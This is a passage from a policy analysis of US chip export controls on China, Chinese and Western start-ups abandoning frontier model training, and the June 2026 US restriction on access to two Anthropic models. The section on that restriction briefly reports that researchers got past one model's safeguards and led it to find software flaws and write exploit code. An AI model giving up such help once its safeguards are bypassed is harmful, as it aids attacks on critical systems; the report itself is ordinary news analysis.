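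Enforcement may matter more than any of these gaps. According to the BIS announcement, the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the Commerce Department must enforce a rule it did not write. The rule's legal basis is also contested. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited such renting, according to the National Law Review. But BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that BIS thought it needed one.

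### Delays at the developers

Before the rule, China's best models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which draws on dozens of tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Mozilla put the lag at three to six months and Epoch AI at six to seven, and cites an estimate that it could now reach nine. That would be only two or three months more than Epoch AI's estimate.

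ChinaTalk forecasts a larger delay, but it measures the delay in computing power. It estimates how much later Chinese companies will have a given amount of compute than they would have had without the rule. Each additional tenth of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half would add five or six months. ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be smaller than the gap in compute, because followers can learn from leaders, distil their models or steal them.

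The companies began to report trouble almost at once. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors on 18 November that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

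The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, has the most specific dates. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month. It was already behind, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

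These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the companies have reasons to blame Washington for any delay. The rule was also only days old, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the crackdown on distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two affect different work. Limits on distillation slow the later training that turns an existing model into an improved release. Losing rented chips mainly hurts the large pre-training runs behind flagship models, so its full effect should appear later.

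### What a loss of compute costs

As an illustration, if China lost the whole 45% at once and everything else stayed the same, its developers would have 55% of their compute and would need methods 1.8 times as efficient to train the model they had planned. Making up the loss would take about 6.5 months if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or about 4 months if they became 6 times as efficient. Both growth rates are assumptions.

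In practice, a loss of that kind would probably delay developers less. Smuggled chips already running in China will stay there, and some renting will continue. China's remaining stock of chips is also growing. If it triples each year while algorithms also improve threefold, developers recover the loss in a little over 3 months. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so losing compute may also slow algorithmic progress and lengthen the delay.

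The effect of a difference in growth rates increases over time. Ignoring algorithms for now, suppose the leader and the follower start with equal compute, and the leader's grows fivefold each year while the follower's grows threefold.

| Leader's compute, as a multiple of the start | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | After 12 months | After 17.6 months | 5.6 months |
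| 25 | After 24 months | After 35.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 125 | After 36 months | After 52.7 months | 16.7 months |

The follower's delay grows by almost six months for every year of the leader's progress. If both sides also share algorithms that improve threefold a year, the delay grows by about 2.8 months instead. But the follower never has to stop, because its compute triples every year and its models keep improving.

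The arithmetic also overstates how much compute matters. 80,000 Hours puts the American compute advantage at 16-fold. With algorithms improving threefold a year, that should leave China about two and a half years behind, but the measured lag is 6.5 months. Borrowing, learning from the leader and getting more from each chip seem to have made up most of the difference. If American developers can stop the borrowing, the compute gap could start to lengthen the lag, so the measures against distillation and the chip rule may do more together than either would alone.

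If the lag grew, a company's customers could switch to the leader's model. But for a government that wants a model it controls for its army and factories, a 2030 model two years behind the leader's could still be far more useful than the best model of 2026. So V might fall for the company while it rose for the state.

### Pushing out the weaker developers

Chip controls could reduce the number of Chinese companies at the frontier. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips and first claim on the best Chinese ones, as well as other businesses that pay for AI research. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need new models to raise money. "Without cash-generating businesses to fall back on, stalling out is an existential risk," Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar said in an article carried by Hindustan Times. An investor in Shanghai worried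 that engineers would change jobs or leave the country.

If Moonshot ran out of money, its researchers and the chips it rented in China would probably go to a rival. 01.AI and Baichuan stopped training frontier models before the November rule, and other Chinese companies continued. Chip controls have made the industry smaller, but it still has three rich developers and a government with a strong interest in their success. That government may also find a smaller industry easier to direct.

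Losing access to the best chips would hardly affect most Chinese firms that use AI. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told AFP that few developers of AI applications train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Firms that don't train their own still need someone else to keep supplying models.

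### A protected market for Chinese chips

Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to buy a slower Huawei chip with less familiar software. The controls removed much of Huawei's competition. Its share of the Chinese market for AI processors reached a fifth in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to the broker Everbright Securities. Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s also protects Huawei from competition.

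Developers have responded by turning to Chinese chips. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Success would be the first strong sign that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, wrote that China's AI models faced their darkest hour, but he also told AFP that the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch.

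Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips, according to Kok and colleagues. One of Huawei's biggest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Still, Huawei seems to be moving faster than expected. The Institute for Progress had thought it would not match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, but Huawei has since said that its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will be ready in the first quarter of that year, three quarters ahead of plan. It is not yet known how well the chip will perform or how many Huawei can make.

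The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise without Chinese companies making any more chips. If they sold 40 units and foreign companies sold 60, and foreign sales then fell to 5, the domestic share would rise to 89% while China got less than half as many chips. It is more useful to know how much computing power Chinese factories produce and whether developers can run it reliably for months at a time. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out.

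Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips instead of encouraging it to build its own. Sweden is the best precedent for his view, but the United States supplied it with cheap uranium on the condition that it accept inspections and not use the uranium in weapons. The licences for H200 sales to China required exporters to prove that American buyers would not face shortages, and required Chinese customers to set up compliance procedures. They did not require China to give up frontier development, so the sales would have made it dependent on American chips without restraining its work on AI.

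Supporters of controls reply that Beijing decided on self-reliance long ago and would pursue it whatever Washington sold. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, says the Chinese intend "to either steal the technology or build the technology, or both". Beijing's rejection of the H200s supports his view, because it turned down American chips it could have had. It is also evidence against China giving up, since it shows that the government will accept a longer lag to become independent.

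Cai disapproves of the controls but is more cautious than many on either side about how much they add to that resolve. Unlike those who expect pressure to make China stronger automatically, Cai expects higher costs first, then a push towards substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies copied one another or settled for low-grade replacements, the pressure might entrench the gap.

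Washington could also lose its leverage, as it did over South Africa's uranium. Once China has paid for factories that can make good chips, its cost of continuing (C) falls and later controls have less effect. The controls are strongest now and will probably weaken, though nobody knows whether that will take three years or fifteen.

### Would an early lead compound?

The case for tight controls is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. Developers already use their models to write code and improve chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) that "full" recursive self-improvement, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, is not yet possible but may be close. The report describes a debate over its importance. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think the first to achieve it could gain a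 decisive lead, while Huang and others see it as another step in ordinary development.

A leader's advantage can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the speed of research once it can do most of the work, and that the leader reaches this point 6.5 months before the follower. In those months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 13 months at the old speed, so the gap in capability has doubled by the time the follower reaches the same point. The follower's research then doubles in speed too, so it covers the same progress in 6.5 months and remains 6.5 months behind.

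The lag grows only if the leader's research keeps accelerating more than the follower's. Compute could cause this, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of its AI researchers and more experiments. If so, the American advantage in chips would matter much more once AI did the research than it does now. Distillation, published methods and stolen models would help the follower keep up, and researchers might run out of easy improvements. No one has observed full self-improvement, so the size of the effect is a guess.

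Even if a rival's lead kept compounding, China would probably keep developing frontier AI unless its leaders were sure they had lost for good. It might also try to steal the rival's model or sabotage its project.

Some Americans want a longer lead for a different reason, so that the United States can slow down without China overtaking it. Delaying China would be enough for this. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the demand for a larger lead comes more from fear of losing than from any measured gap. If she is right, the United States may use the extra months gained from chip controls to race further ahead. Rhodium argues that the United States could risk slowing down only if China slowed as well, which makes tight controls a precondition for American restraint.

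### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each policy has two possible outcomes, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

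| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would make the American advantage 17 times instead of 5 if Chinese chipmakers struggle, but only 5 times instead of 3 if they do well. So by 2030 the result may depend more on SMIC, CXMT and Huawei than on BIS, and the limits on chipmaking equipment may matter more than the limits on chips.

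Rhodium's scenarios also show why controls alone are so unlikely to end China's program. Even one-seventeenth of American computing power would be a great deal, because American capacity is growing quickly. Chinese companies could still train models, though they would have to choose which ones, train them less often and serve fewer customers. Rhodium thinks the most likely course is a muddle between the two policies, because the White House worries about Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

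### What a decision to forgo would look like

Governments that gave up nuclear weapons programs left visible evidence. Sweden's government refused to fund extended weapons research, South Africa shut its enrichment plant, and trucks filled Taiwan's plutonium plant with concrete. A Chinese decision to forgo frontier AI would presumably leave similar traces. The government might forbid training runs above a certain size or withdraw its support for them. Developers would cancel flagship models and move their chips from training to serving customers. Huawei would drop its plans for training chips, and Chinese companies would build on models from abroad. To count as abandonment, the decision would also have to last for years.

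As of early December 2026, the evidence suggests that Chinese companies have not abandoned frontier AI. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the use of its chatbot, for example by capping the length of documents it will read, to free computing power for training. Z.ai is still building a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), four times as many as its current model. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Huawei has announced new AI chips for 2027, 2028 and 2029.

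If China has quietly retreated from frontier AI, the best evidence is a difference in emphasis. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were running several AI races. He said they cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about reaching human-level general AI, though DeepSeek and Alibaba also talked about that goal. He attributed this partly to the shortage of computing power and capital, so the controls may already have changed what China tries to do, beyond delaying it. But Chan also described an aggressive drive for self-sufficiency in chips, and Cai says that valuing applications "does not mean abandoning frontier innovation".

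Sweden's nuclear weapons program is a reason not to dismiss abandonment altogether. Before the government renounced the bomb by signing the NPT in 1968, the program had been fading for years as other priorities came first. Something similar could happen in China if domestic chips kept disappointing and cheaper models did most of what the economy needed. But Sweden's civilian industry no longer had a use for bomb material, while every Chinese developer would still gain from a better model.

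Washington has also never asked China to stop, or offered it anything for doing so. BIS described the controls in its announcement as protecting American technology, and no licence depends on a Chinese promise about training. Taiwan stopped its nuclear weapons program because it stood to lose American protection and reactor fuel, and it knew what it had to do to keep them. China does not depend on the United States for its defence, and it began developing AI long before the controls. By Miller's account of sanctions on nuclear programs, pressure usually fails in such cases.

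DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test of the controls. If DeepSeek can train it well on Huawei's chips, the controls will have become less effective. If not, Beijing can let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would shorten the lag but hurt China's own chipmakers. Refusing them again would lengthen the delay, but China would have begun to abandon the frontier only if its labs then gave up their large training runs.

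## Companies that stopped training frontier models: 01.AI, Baichuan and Western counterparts

China's largest developers have kept training frontier models under the chip controls, but two of its best-funded start-ups have stopped. 01.AI broke up its model-training team in December 2024, and Baichuan switched from general-purpose models to medicine the following spring. The Chinese press had counted both among the country's six "AI tigers", along with Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. Start-ups have no army to equip and usually no other business to fund their research, so if chip controls can make any developer give up frontier AI, start-ups should be the first to do so.

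### 01.AI, 2023 to 2026

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business, founded 01.AI in May 2023 to build frontier models, and investors valued it at $1 billion within eight months. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reports that the company stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American ban, got more H100s from its investor Alibaba, and added some slower H800s. Lee told Rai that 01.AI was nearly profitable. He expected to be "steps behind" when OpenAI released GPT-5, and said he would rather make AI affordable than build ever larger models.

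That autumn the Chinese press reported that some of the tigers had given up pre-training. Lee replied on 16 October 2024, at the launch of a model called Yi-Lightning, that 01.AI would "never abandon pre-training". According to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), he added that funding and chips would not be a problem for any of the six companies that had the talent and determination. Yi-Lightning had just overtaken a five-month-old version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public ranking based on blind comparisons. Lee said the training run used 2,000 chips for six weeks and cost a little over $3 million. But he also noted that others were training on 100,000 chips, and he doubted he could narrow the gap. He expected fewer companies to pre-train in future because of the cost.

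Kai-Fu Lee's team at 01.AI was already losing people. Its leader, Huang Wenhao, had joined ByteDance in August, and Li Xiangang, another core member, had returned to the property company Ke Holdings (Wu and Lu, 2025, *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*).

In mid-December Lee told the pre-training and infrastructure teams that he was reassigning them. According to TechNode, the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported instead that he had laid off both teams, including the Silicon Valley staff. By the end of the month Alibaba's model-building division, Tongyi, had offered jobs to the pre-training staff, and Alibaba Cloud had made offers to the infrastructure staff. On 2 January 2025, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced a joint laboratory. Wu and Lu's sources said Alibaba Cloud had agreed a price for a team of about 60 people, but Lee denied selling it.

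Lee explained the arrangement in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. Alibaba would lead the laboratory and train the very large models, which 01.AI would use as "teachers" for its own smaller models, none larger than Yi-Lightning. Within three months, 01.AI had given up the smaller models too and was relying on DeepSeek's free ones.

By July 2026 01.AI had about 240 employees and built no foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. It adapts Chinese open models for companies and sells them software that organises their data. About half its business is outside China. Lee calls it "the Palantir of China", after the American data company, and plans to list it in Hong Kong in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. In September it closed its public model platform.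 A month later state-backed investors in Hangzhou agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) reports. Local government was willing to back the company after it left the frontier, which fits Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers care more about wide adoption than about human-level AI.

### Cost, open models and chips

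Lee's most consistent explanation is cost. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand or a billion people use it. If a development program costs $500 million a year, a company with 5 million users needs $100 from each, and one with 500 million users needs $1. Lee said in the spring of 2025 that only a company with hundreds of millions of users could justify pre-training, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*. He put Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance in that group. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, about $14 million.

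Yi-Lightning was cheap, but staying near the frontier would have been expensive. An October 2024 report by 36Kr, published in English by KrASIA, cites Elon Musk's estimate that the chips for training GPT-5 would cost more than $700 million, which was also the size of an average recent funding round among the Chinese tigers. Buying the chips would have used up a whole round, leaving nothing for salaries, and investors were already pessimistic about the next round.

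In 2026 Lee also attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment", which he said had altered the economics of training, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO*. The dates don't support this explanation for his most important decision, to break up the team, because he did that before DeepSeek became famous in late January 2025. DeepSeek's rise does explain why 01.AI then stopped making smaller models as well.

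Other open models had been hurting the tigers for longer. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, one client cut its offer to a Chinese start-up by 90%, KrASIA reports. An account manager at an AI company said most of the industry's sales to businesses had halved in the first half of 2024. In the inequality, free models raise S and also lower V, because customers will pay less for a company's own model.

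How much chips mattered is harder to judge. Lee denied in October 2024 that they were a constraint, and in January 2025 he mentioned technology restrictions only as a reason for China to keep training large models. But a founder who needs investors has good reason to play down a shortage. Chips and money are also hard to separate as causes, because export controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, and a company may notice only the higher cost. In Capgemini's 2026 interview *Open vs. closed AI models*, Lee called the controls a "double-edged sword" that limited Chinese companies and also made them more efficient.

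The other four tigers were in much the same position, under the same controls, and carried on. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, and in July 2026 Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to do so, according to The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year*. So at most, the controls made a difficult business worse.

### Was Baichuan one of the two?

36Kr reported in October 2024 that two of the six tigers had cut back their pre-training teams, but did not name the companies. It said one of them earned most of its money from a productivity tool sold abroad and was moving that tool from its own model to OpenAI's. This sounds like 01.AI, which sold an assistant called PopAi overseas, but the match is imperfect because Lee later said that such tools had brought in only 20% to 30% of 2024 revenue.

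The other company had started by selling to Chinese businesses and released consumer apps in mid-2024. Baichuan fits, but so does Zhipu, which the same report describes in similar terms and which went on to train some of China's best models. Baichuan also kept building models after the report, launching one for the finance industry around the end of 2024 and pre-training a medical model early in 2025. It may well have been the other company, in the sense that it was cutting back, but it had not yet stopped training models.

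Wang Xiaochuan and Ru Liyun, former executives of the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in March 2023. It raised about $1 billion from investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, and reached a valuation of $2.75 billion in July 2024, according to The Wire China (2025). In April 2025 Wang told staff that the company was doing too many things and would focus on medicine. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes this as a move to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed.

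Baijing Lab's *Baichuan's Last Co-founder Leaves* (2026) reports that almost all the co-founders opposed the decision and that Wang overrode them with his veto. A former employee said that Baichuan earned more than 100 million yuan in 2024 from selling access to its models, far less than the cost of training them. People in the industry also feared spending heavily to match GPT-4, only for OpenAI or a large Chinese company to release an equally good model for free.

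Wang then cut the staff to fewer than 300, and by mid-2026 he was the only co-founder left. Baichuan released its latest medical model, M4, that May. At the start of 2026 it still had about 3 billion yuan (roughly $420 million) and was considering a listing in 2027, according to a profile of Wang on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Baichuan left the frontier race when it could still afford to continue for a while, because Wang did not think he could win.

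Baijing Lab thinks Baichuan's founder gave up too early. Writing software turned out to be the first big market for capable models, and Ru had wanted Baichuan to pursue it. Zhipu did, and its share price had risen more than sixfold in 2026 by July. Moonshot's valuation reached $30 billion. MiniMax also kept training models, but its shares fell by over 40% in the same months. Whether founders quit depends on what they believe their programs will be worth, so the success of Zhipu and Moonshot will make other founders slower to quit.

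### Exits without chip controls

American and European start-ups were leaving at the same time, although they could buy any chip they could afford. By October 2024, Fortune was reporting on start-ups that had stopped competing to build large language models (Lazzaro 2024, *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*).

Inflection, the California company behind the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, eleven times the number of chips Lee used for Yi-Lightning. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Adept, which built AI systems to operate office software, made a similar deal with Amazon that June. Adept said that developing its own models would have meant spending a lot of attention on raising money. In August the role-playing chatbot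 company Character.AI said it would build on other developers' models, and its two founders went to Google. The German company Aleph Alpha followed in September, when its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

| Company | Faced chip controls | Changed course | Reason given or reported | Turned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | No | March 2024 | Little revenue from its chatbot | Business software |
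| Adept | No | June 2024 | Cost of raising money for models | AI agents for businesses |
| Character.AI | No | August 2024 | Wanted to focus on users and later training | Its app, on others' models |
| Aleph Alpha | No | September 2024 | A model alone was not a business | Software for companies and governments |
| 01.AI | Yes | December 2024 | Only tech giants could bear the cost | Data software, on others' models |
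| Baichuan | Yes | April 2025 | Too many lines of work | Medical AI |

The four Western companies left before either Chinese one, for much the same reasons, so a start-up can clearly give up the frontier without chip controls. Controls don't force a start-up to leave either, since some of the tigers remain, but they could still affect the decision. Suppose a start-up's program is worth 50 to it and costs 40, and it could earn 5 by building on free models instead. It nets 10 and continues. If controls raise the cost to 48, it nets 2, less than the 5 it could earn otherwise, and stops. But if better free models reduce the value of its own program from 50 to 42, it also nets 2 and stops, even without controls.

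For 01.AI and Baichuan, the value of training frontier models fell as the cost rose, and nobody knows exactly how much of the cost was due to US policy. The Western exits suggest that the market would probably have pushed both companies out within a year or two anyway, but they don't prove it, because a list of companies that quit is weak evidence of how many would have quit under different rules.

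### Where the staff, knowledge and customers go

01.AI meets the definition of abandonment as far as a single company can, except that not enough years have passed. It stopped training frontier models, gave up its team and its platform, and shows no sign of restarting. But its researchers could continue the work at a rival company. Alibaba had job offers ready within weeks, and Lee said those who still dreamed of human-level AI were welcome to join the Alibaba-led laboratory. When Taiwan stopped its nuclear weapons program, Taiwanese work on the bomb ended, and its engineers had no rival Taiwanese project to join.

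Inflection left the field, but its people helped Microsoft, a much richer company, enter it. Mustafa Suleyman, who had run Inflection, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and in August 2025 his group released a large language model trained on about 15,000 H100s.

The knowledge also remains available. Baichuan released four open models in its first six months, and anyone who downloaded them can still use them. The customers move as well. 01.AI now adapts DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM for its clients, so a former competitor spreads its rivals' models. Its chips, as far as Lee's account goes, were rented capacity that a cloud company could simply let to someone else. (He said in January 2025 that 01.AI owned none, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier stockpile.)

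A company's exit can speed up frontier development. Suppose two companies, each with 60 researchers and 2,000 chips, are training similar models. If one stops and the other takes over its staff and chips, the remaining company can train one model with twice the computing power. The industry spends as much as before but no longer duplicates work.

Some of the effort behind frontier models does disappear when companies stop training them. Li Xiangang went to a property company, Baichuan's remaining researchers work on medicine, and investors who lose money on one model developer may not back another. But these losses are small compared with what the larger companies are adding.

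### Would a smaller field find it easier to stop?

In March 2025 Lee predicted that only three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance) and perhaps four American ones (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI) would survive, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). If he is right, the survivors might find it easier to agree to stop training frontier models. Each company would have to trust or monitor all the others, and seven companies form only 21 pairs, while twenty would form 190. There would also be fewer data centres to inspect and fewer chief executives to persuade.

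This is a reasonable hope, and the high cost of training makes it more likely. But the number of Chinese developers has fallen more slowly than Lee expected. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun were all still developing models in 2026, although the November chip rule may yet force some of them to stop.

The companies that quit are the ones that lose least by quitting. Suppose ten companies would need compensation of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to stop, for a total of 55. If the five with the least at stake quit on their own, the total needed to stop the rest falls to 40. But if their customers move to the remaining five and bring that 15 of value with them, the total returns to 55. There are then fewer companies to persuade, but each has more to lose by stopping, and the average compensation needed rises from 5.5 to 11.

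An agreement would also have to bind the companies that could catch up with the leaders within a year or two, and there are more of these than there are leaders. If the leaders stopped, Moonshot or a well-funded newcomer could hire experienced people, start from an open model, and catch up with a frontier that was no longer moving.

### What the leaders would give up

Baijing Lab wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI that year in revenue and valuation. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. An August report put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. A jump that large in six weeks suggests that the reports measured different things or that one was wrong. Even the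 lower OpenAI figure is almost 3,000 times what 01.AI earned in the year it broke up its team.

Spending has grown too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's operating costs were about $7 billion in 2024. In 2026, Lee gave $50 billion as an example of what the top American companies could spend on training and Chinese companies could not. He said Chinese companies spent less than a tenth as much as their American rivals. Stopping would save most of that money, though a company that stopped alone would soon lose customers to better models.

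Stock market listings further discourage companies from stopping frontier training. Zhipu and MiniMax already answer to public shareholders, and Moonshot and DeepSeek plan to list. A founder who owns most of a company can change its purpose over his colleagues' objections, as Wang did at Baichuan, but this is much harder once outside shareholders have invested on the promise of better models.

01.AI could easily replace frontier training with other work, because its clients wanted help with their data and did not much mind whose model provided it. Lee expected revenue in the first quarter of 2025, just after the break-up, to equal that of all of 2024. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers, by contrast, mostly pay for the model itself.

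## Countries that rely on foreign models: can access replace a national program?

When 01.AI stopped training its own models, it could build on other companies' models. Most governments are in a similar position, though they never had a frontier developer to give up. They can buy access to American models, download Chinese ones, or try to build their own. If access were good and reliable, its value as a substitute (S) would be high, and a government might be content never to start a program. In June 2026 the United States showed its allies how quickly it could withdraw access to American models.

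### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that runs its economy on American or Chinese models lets the supplier raise prices, copy sensitive data, hold back the best versions or cut off service. A country that limits its use of these models to avoid those risks may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. The paper estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

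In *Import Imperatives*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that no other country can build frontier AI alone. It would need capital, energy, chips and talent, and then enough revenue to pay for the next model. The most ambitious plans elsewhere would only match what the United States had a year earlier. Leicht worries most about projects that fail slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion, and keeps hearing that it is going well, may wait another year or two before looking for an alternative. It may also push its firms and civil servants to use the champion's weaker product.

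Leicht would have countries import frontier AI instead, under long-term agreements between governments and developers. If a supplier raises prices, a country can switch, provided its software works with more than one model. If a supplier runs short of computing power and serves its home market first, a country can draw on data centres in several places. Leicht considers a complete cut-off a distant possibility, but recommends preparing for one with some secure domestic computing for national security work and a fallback developer, somewhat behind the frontier, in a friendly country.

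The NPT similarly offered its members civilian technology in place of a weapons program. But a country that relies on a hosted model loses access as soon as the supplier switches it off, whereas a power station can keep running on stored fuel.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to find flaws in their own software. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access, in sectors such as energy, water and health.

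On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when it tested them. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government lifted the order after Anthropic added a filter against the technique.

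Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved it on 26 June. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to selected American organisations. The foreign users who had been checking power and water systems with Mythos 5 therefore still had to wait, even though exporting it no longer required a licence.

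National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports what it calls the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write to a single company to say it now needs a licence for a certain export. The letter to Anthropic had a shaky legal basis. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

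According to the essay, using a hosted model probably doesn't count as an export, because the user receives only its answers, not its parameters or code. BIS's earlier view that its rules did not cover rented computing supports this. The government could reply that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though an expert could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Washington withdrew it a week later, so allies still don't know whether an American court would stop a future one.

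### How allied governments reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met the heads of the AI companies in France on 17 June. The allies arrived unsettled, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would also suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised the same concern, according to Clubic. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said AI should be available to all countries but that Europe also had to catch up (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)).

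G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to the most advanced US models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, and Canada supported it (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). Neither idea produced a binding agreement. According to Clubic, Washington also turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

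European politicians mostly concluded that Europe needed its own models. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said Europe could not remain an open market dependent on technology that others designed and controlled. Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* collects these reactions.

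European researchers were more divided. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe has to develop and run capable models itself. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats.

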